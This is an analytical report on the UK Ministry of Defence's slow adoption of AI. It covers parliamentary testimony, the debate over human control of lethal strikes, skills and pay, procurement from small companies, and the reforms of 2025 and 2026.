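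Some in government now want more freedom than Copinger-Symes described. To Vima reported that the armed forces minister Al Carns said in 2026 that it must be possible to take the human out of the process when required, because adversaries would not follow the same rules. According to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*, international lawyers say that no specific British commitment explicitly bans removing humans from targeting decisions. Copinger-Symes had used much the same argument from competition to support faster adoption, but Carns used it against the limit Copinger-Symes had set. A minister might argue that strikes without human approval are still "context-appropriate" because people designed and launched the weapon, but it would be much harder to call those people "quite close" to the killing.

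A person who approves every strike may still have little control if the proposals come too quickly. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, published in August 2026 by the defence think tank RUSI, recommends delegating more authority so that forces can act rapidly, while keeping robust legal and ethical safeguards as automation speeds up targeting.

### Who checks the checkers?

Copinger-Symes's assurances depended on the ministry following its own procedures, which outsiders could see little of. The government had told the Lords that transparency and challenge were central to its approach. "We have not found this yet to be the case," the committee wrote. It asked the ministry to publish the minutes of its AI ethics panel and have the panel look at autonomous weapons.

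The government accepted that it had more to do and promised to publish the minutes of all six meetings. It said that autonomous weapons were already within the panel's remit, although in 2022 the ministry had said the panel played no part in policy on lethal ones. As an example of the panel's work, it said that in September 2023 members had discussed a report on how three of the ministry's research projects were trying to apply the ethical principles. This is some evidence that "responsible" had a practical meaning, at least in research, but it does not cover weapons in service. When Browne asked when the ministry would resume publishing the results of Article 36 reviews, Cartlidge said only that publication was subject to national security.

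Critics made the same complaint in 2026. Cole and Wilkinson want transparency about how the government deploys military AI. Iain Overton of the charity Action on Armed Violence argues in *Britain's military AI revolution* (2026) that secrecy, dependence on private contractors and weak safeguards put human control in doubt. In a second article, *Autonomous military targeting* (2026), he criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. If he is right, this is the most damaging criticism of the ministry's claim to use AI responsibly, because the first of its own principles requires it to consider a system's effects on civilians. The failure would also weaken what Copinger-Symes told the Lords about learning from every mission, since a unit cannot learn from harm that was never recorded.

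## What did he say was slowing adoption, and what has changed since?

Asked in March 2024 whether defence had the resources and skills to keep up, Copinger-Symes said, "The easy answer is no." According to the Defence Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2024), he added that the whole country was short of both, and probably the West as well. He thought the ministry was doing the right things to address the shortage, but not yet as quickly as he would like.

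In his frankest answer to MPs, Copinger-Symes attributed much of the slow adoption to a problem outside the ministry, a national shortage of AI specialists. That shortage doesn't explain why the ministry was slow to use the specialists it had. He came closer to explaining that when he talked about how the department was organised.

### Going quickly or going together

Sarah Atherton, the MP who asked about skills, had just told the witnesses that others described defence AI as pockets of excellence without scale or cohesion. Copinger-Symes said that was "not a bad way of describing it". He said every large organisation had to balance "moving quickly on your own and going a long way together".

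He said first that building useful software requires a soldier or intelligence analyst to work alongside the programmer. But a unit with an urgent mission is tempted to buy its own cloud service and tools, and he admitted that "we do a lot of that". Each purchase may make sense to the unit, but the ministry can end up paying for cloud services "15 or 50,000 times", and large organisations often find that they have bought the same dataset more than once. The resulting systems may also be unable to exchange information in a war.

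He wanted the ministry to provide cloud services and data centrally, and the Integration Design Authority, which Strategic Command was setting up, to make sure the armed services' systems worked together. Cartlidge described the authority as a "failsafe watchdog" that could spot when a programme had missed something important. Such oversight can catch a bad purchase, but it can't supply the cloud services a unit needs soon.

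The ministry was late in providing cloud hosting for Secret data, which it had promised in 2022 to deliver by the end of that year. Lincoln told MPs that a version on the ministry's own premises had been running since early 2023, but that the department now had too many secret clouds and was trying to converge on one. It was still looking for a commercial provider, which would bring more sophisticated tools. The full Defence Committee took over the Defence Sub-Committee's inquiry after the July 2024 election. In its January 2025 report, it concluded that the ministry had missed its target. Palantir, a software company, told the inquiry that the new date was the end of 2024.

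Copinger-Symes was right that the two aims conflict, but the ministry made the conflict worse by delivering its shared services late. A unit that buys its own cloud when a good shared one is available wastes money. If the shared one is a year or two late, though, buying its own may be the only way to do the job.

### Finding and keeping specialists

Pay was the most obvious obstacle to recruiting specialists. In the AI in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Lincoln said, when Baroness Doocey pressed him, that the ministry's AI salaries could be around 50 per cent of private-sector pay, or less, depending on the role. A new pay framework for data and digital staff would add roughly 10 per cent.

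Six months later, after the ministry had introduced the framework, Lincoln gave MPs a more encouraging account of it. He said it broadly offered the median private-sector rate and could add as much as £18,000 a year to pay in three civil service grades. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier figures. The difference may arise because the median for all digital jobs is well below what a good AI specialist can earn. An official on £60,000 who could earn £120,000 elsewhere would still be £42,000 short with the full supplement.

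Copinger-Symes accepted that the ministry would never compete on pay. He told the Lords that people stayed because the mission was "awesome", and that people who worked on AI in banks were better paid but less fascinated by their jobs. He expected many specialists to leave after five or seven years, but did not think this mattered because the country would still benefit from their skills in industry or the intelligence agencies.

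Copinger-Symes may be right about the mission, but the ministry brought no evidence to test his claim. When Doocey asked how many key people it had lost in the previous three years, Lincoln had no figures. Even if a departure helps the country, it can hurt a team that loses the only person who understands its software. Copinger-Symes's argument holds better for the ministry if some of those who leave come back or keep helping part-time.

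Several of his remedies were meant to make that easier. He pointed to the Haythornthwaite review, a 2023 study of careers and incentives in the armed forces, which favoured "zig-zag" careers between defence and industry. He also wanted closer work with universities, more apprenticeships and greater use of reservists. He said some reservists with valuable technical skills were already serving part-time for pay, while others gave their time free. Some had spent a few years in the Royal Signals, left to build a career in cyber security, and later returned.

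Lincoln said that defence had 20,000 apprentices and was sponsoring more than 100 PhDs. The apprentices learn every kind of trade, so the 20,000 figure is a poor measure of AI training. Copinger-Symes said the forces could recruit apprentices for aptitude and teach them the skills afterwards. That helps in the long run, but it doesn't supply experienced engineers now. Simon Harwood of the defence company Leonardo UK liked the idea of zig-zag careers but told the inquiry that earlier attempts had proved difficult.

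The Defence Committee agreed with Copinger-Symes about flexible careers. More fundamentally, it found that the ministry had published so little about which AI skills it needed that outsiders could not judge how far short it was. The ministry had appointed someone to lead on AI talent and skills in June 2024 but was still developing the skills framework it had promised in 2022.

### Small companies and secret data

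Much of the best AI comes from small companies, and many of them found the ministry a slow and confusing customer. Lincoln told the Lords in September 2023 that the ministry used to take around 240 days to reach a contract. Commercial X, a small team within the ministry's commercial function, had cut the average to 120 days. According to Cartlidge, once a company had won a contract this way, the ministry could buy more from it, up to £50 million, without repeating the full procurement process.

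Halving the time is an improvement, and two companies that gave evidence, Palantir and Faculty AI, praised the team. But 120 days is still a long time for a start-up. In the Defence Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2024) of 20 February, Simona Soare of Lancaster University said that a start-up needs at least £25,000 a month to survive. On her figure, a company would need about £100,000 to survive a four-month wait for a contract. Edward Stringer, a retired air marshal, said a friend had expected to need a couple of years to make the ministry understand what his company offered, but it took more than four. Most of such a delay probably comes before contract drafting begins, so the average would not capture it.

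Copinger-Symes told MPs that "none of us feels that we are moving quickly enough for SMEs" (small and medium-sized enterprises). He did not claim Commercial X as his own work, and called it a disruptive band that had support from the top but had grown from below.

Small companies also need data to train their systems. Lincoln said in March 2024 that the ministry was providing developers with more than 60 datasets, about a petabyte (a million gigabytes) in all, and had just begun providing data at higher classifications. Copinger-Symes added that some of the datasets went to companies that could not afford to buy the data themselves.

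Secret data is harder to share because a company needs cleared staff and approved premises. Atherton asked whether the ministry could offer a shared secure facility. Copinger-Symes said it could in theory, and to some extent already did, though probably not as much as people would like. His workaround was for companies to develop their models on less sensitive data, or on synthetic data that did not need to be secret, and bring the models into the ministry's secure systems later.

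Synthetic data would let a company begin work before it had clearance for everything. But the company would still need security checks later to test the model on real secret data, which is when the weaknesses of synthetic data would matter most. Andrew van der Lem of Faculty AI told MPs that a non-traditional supplier cannot provide a solution if its people do not get clearance quickly. His company reported that clearance had recently improved, but that small firms still struggled to get their computer systems certified. The committee accepted that the ministry had diagnosed the problem, but found that developers could not always access the data easily, which suggests that the 60 datasets were only a start.

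### Who was supposed to drive it?

Copinger-Symes also thought senior leaders had to learn about the technology, since most had not grown up with it. He told the Lords that the most senior military and civilian figures in defence met about every six weeks to learn from technologists, companies and the ministry's scientists, and that "a lot" of this focused on AI. He said it had been quite difficult to suggest to the head of the armed forces and the ministry's top civil servant that their most senior leaders needed to learn, but they had agreed. The following March, Lincoln told MPs that about 40 leaders had joined the programme and that one of its six sessions so far had been on AI. Copinger-Symes's description now seems to overstate the focus on AI, although the subject may well have come up in the other five sessions.

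The chair, Emma Lewell-Buck, opened that hearing by saying witnesses had described a "say-do gap", in which the ministry's rhetoric about AI ran ahead of its actions. She asked how the ministry measured progress. Cartlidge cited a project that used AI to help maintain Wildcat helicopters and kept more of them available to fly. He said it was possible to measure the results of a single project like this, but not straightforward to do so across the whole department. Lincoln said the ministry had made substantial progress on the strategy's actions and offered to write with details.

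Stringer, one of the sharpest witnesses, had been director general of joint force development in his last post before he retired, so he knew the difficulty first-hand. He asked whether defence was behaving like Amazon or like a traditional bookshop with a slightly better website. He did not disagree with the Defence AI Strategy, but he recognised whole paragraphs from documents he and his colleagues had written in 2018.

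He agreed with Copinger-Symes about the symptoms. He said good people were working hard in separate places, and the services were developing their own little programmes when they needed shared data. He also thought it pointless to expect an AI expert to spend 20 years on military pay. He wanted the ministry to work closely with companies that paid the market rate instead, though he admitted the ministry would end up covering those salaries through its contracts.

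Copinger-Symes and Stringer differed more over the cause. Copinger-Symes described a tricky balance that any large organisation would face. Stringer blamed the structure of defence, which let each service prepare for the next war from its own point of view. Having once held a similar responsibility for drones, he doubted that a senior official for AI would help much and thought such a person would hold a lot of conferences. He wanted the chief of the defence staff, the head of the armed forces, to take responsibility for the problem and make all three services build towards a common vision.

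Stringer's diagnosis is more convincing, and Copinger-Symes's own example supports it. Units with the money and an urgent reason to buy separate systems will keep buying them until somebody can offer a better shared system or stop them. Copinger-Symes had some ability to offer shared systems but little power to stop units from buying their own. Stringer's proposal also carries a risk, because a stronger headquarters could become another layer of approval. Stringer hoped to avoid that by having the centre set real military problems and letting teams work on them quickly with industry.

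The Defence Committee agreed with much of Stringer's argument. It quoted Copinger-Symes on the balance between speed and coherence, then found that responsibility for AI was spread too widely. It noted that the head of the Defence AI Centre held one-star rank, the lowest of the general and flag officer ranks, and that some witnesses did not know whether the centre had a building. The committee wanted the chief of the defence staff to lead the transformation of the forces, including their use of AI. It wanted Strategic Command to be responsible for keeping AI coherent across the services, which would have given Copinger-Symes's command a clearer mandate.

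The committee was also harsher than Copinger-Symes, who had thought the right things were happening too slowly. It said the ministry still treated AI as "a novelty or a niche interest", and found that the strategy had sensible aims but no clear plan for reaching them or measuring progress. Every major part of defence was supposed to respond to the strategy within six months, either with its own AI plan or by giving AI a prominent place in its other plans. Two and a half years later, only the Army had published a full AI strategy. The committee also said the ministry was good at experiments and prototypes but struggled to turn them into equipment that the forces use widely, and it proposed a dedicated fund to scale up the successful ones. Copinger-Symes had said much less about getting prototypes into wide use.

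Some of the committee's evidence came from companies that would gain from selling the ministry more AI, which is a reason for caution about their complaints. But the missed cloud deadline and the shortage of published plans don't depend on their testimony.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The government's reply came out on 4 April 2025, in the Defence Committee's *Government response to Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence* (2025). Four days later Lord Coaker (2025), a defence minister, said in *Defence*, a written answer to a question in the Lords, that rapid, large-scale adoption was a key priority. He counted more than 400 AI-related projects and programmes and said the Defence AI Centre was pulling them together, though MPs had just found the centre too junior to provide that coherence. In 2022 the ministry had counted more than 200 research and development programmes,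 so activity may have roughly doubled, if the two counts cover the same kinds of work. Neither count shows how many of the projects had reached soldiers, sailors or aviators.

The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 put AI and autonomy near the centre of its plans for the forces, and the government promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027 to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons. Copinger-Symes had talked about making such connections in 2021, and he was still deputy commander when the review appeared. That does not show that he shaped it, as Stringer and others had been pressing for similar changes since at least 2018.

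A wider reorganisation, which the government calls Defence Reform, did more about the leadership problem. It put the chief of the defence staff in command of the heads of the three services for the first time. That is close to what Stringer wanted, but ministers announced it before the committee reported, so the committee can't be credited with this change either. After publishing its 2024 directive on dependable AI, the Ministry of Defence also had each of its component organisations nominate a senior officer for responsible AI, who checks that the organisation has the right processes for following the ethical principles. These officers may make adoption safer, but their job is not to speed it up.

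In June 2026 the Ministry of Defence's most senior leaders sent everyone in defence a letter, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence*. It said that AI would dramatically affect the size and shape of the workforce and the skills it needed, and that every member of defence would be part of the change. It named Defence Reform as the structure for carrying this out. The chief of the defence staff argued for speed in a speech the same year, and the ministry's Rapid AI Delivery Task Force is part of the same effort.

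This answers one of the criticisms from 2024. Senior leaders now present AI as a job for the whole organisation and put their own names to it, whereas before a one-star officer was trying to persuade the services. But a letter and a speech are still statements, and the task force will have narrowed the gap between what defence says and what it does when units are using systems they would otherwise not have had, or would have had to wait years for.

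There is less evidence of AI in service, and some of the clearest predates these announcements. At the March 2024 hearing, Lincoln said the Navy was already using autonomous boats to hunt for mines around Bahrain, and Cartlidge described an AI programme that a small Northern Irish company was providing to the RAF under contract. The ministry therefore had working tools, or something close to them, before the review, the letter or the task force existed, and later policies don't account for everything in use today.

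It is difficult to say how much more AI is in use now, partly because of how the ministry keeps its records. A freedom-of-information request showed in November 2026 that the ministry does not centrally track AI use in policy documents. This doesn't mean it has lost track of AI in weapons or intelligence work, where safety and legal checks should leave a record. But AI use in documents is among the easier kinds to count, and Lewell-Buck had asked two and a half years earlier how the ministry was measuring its progress.
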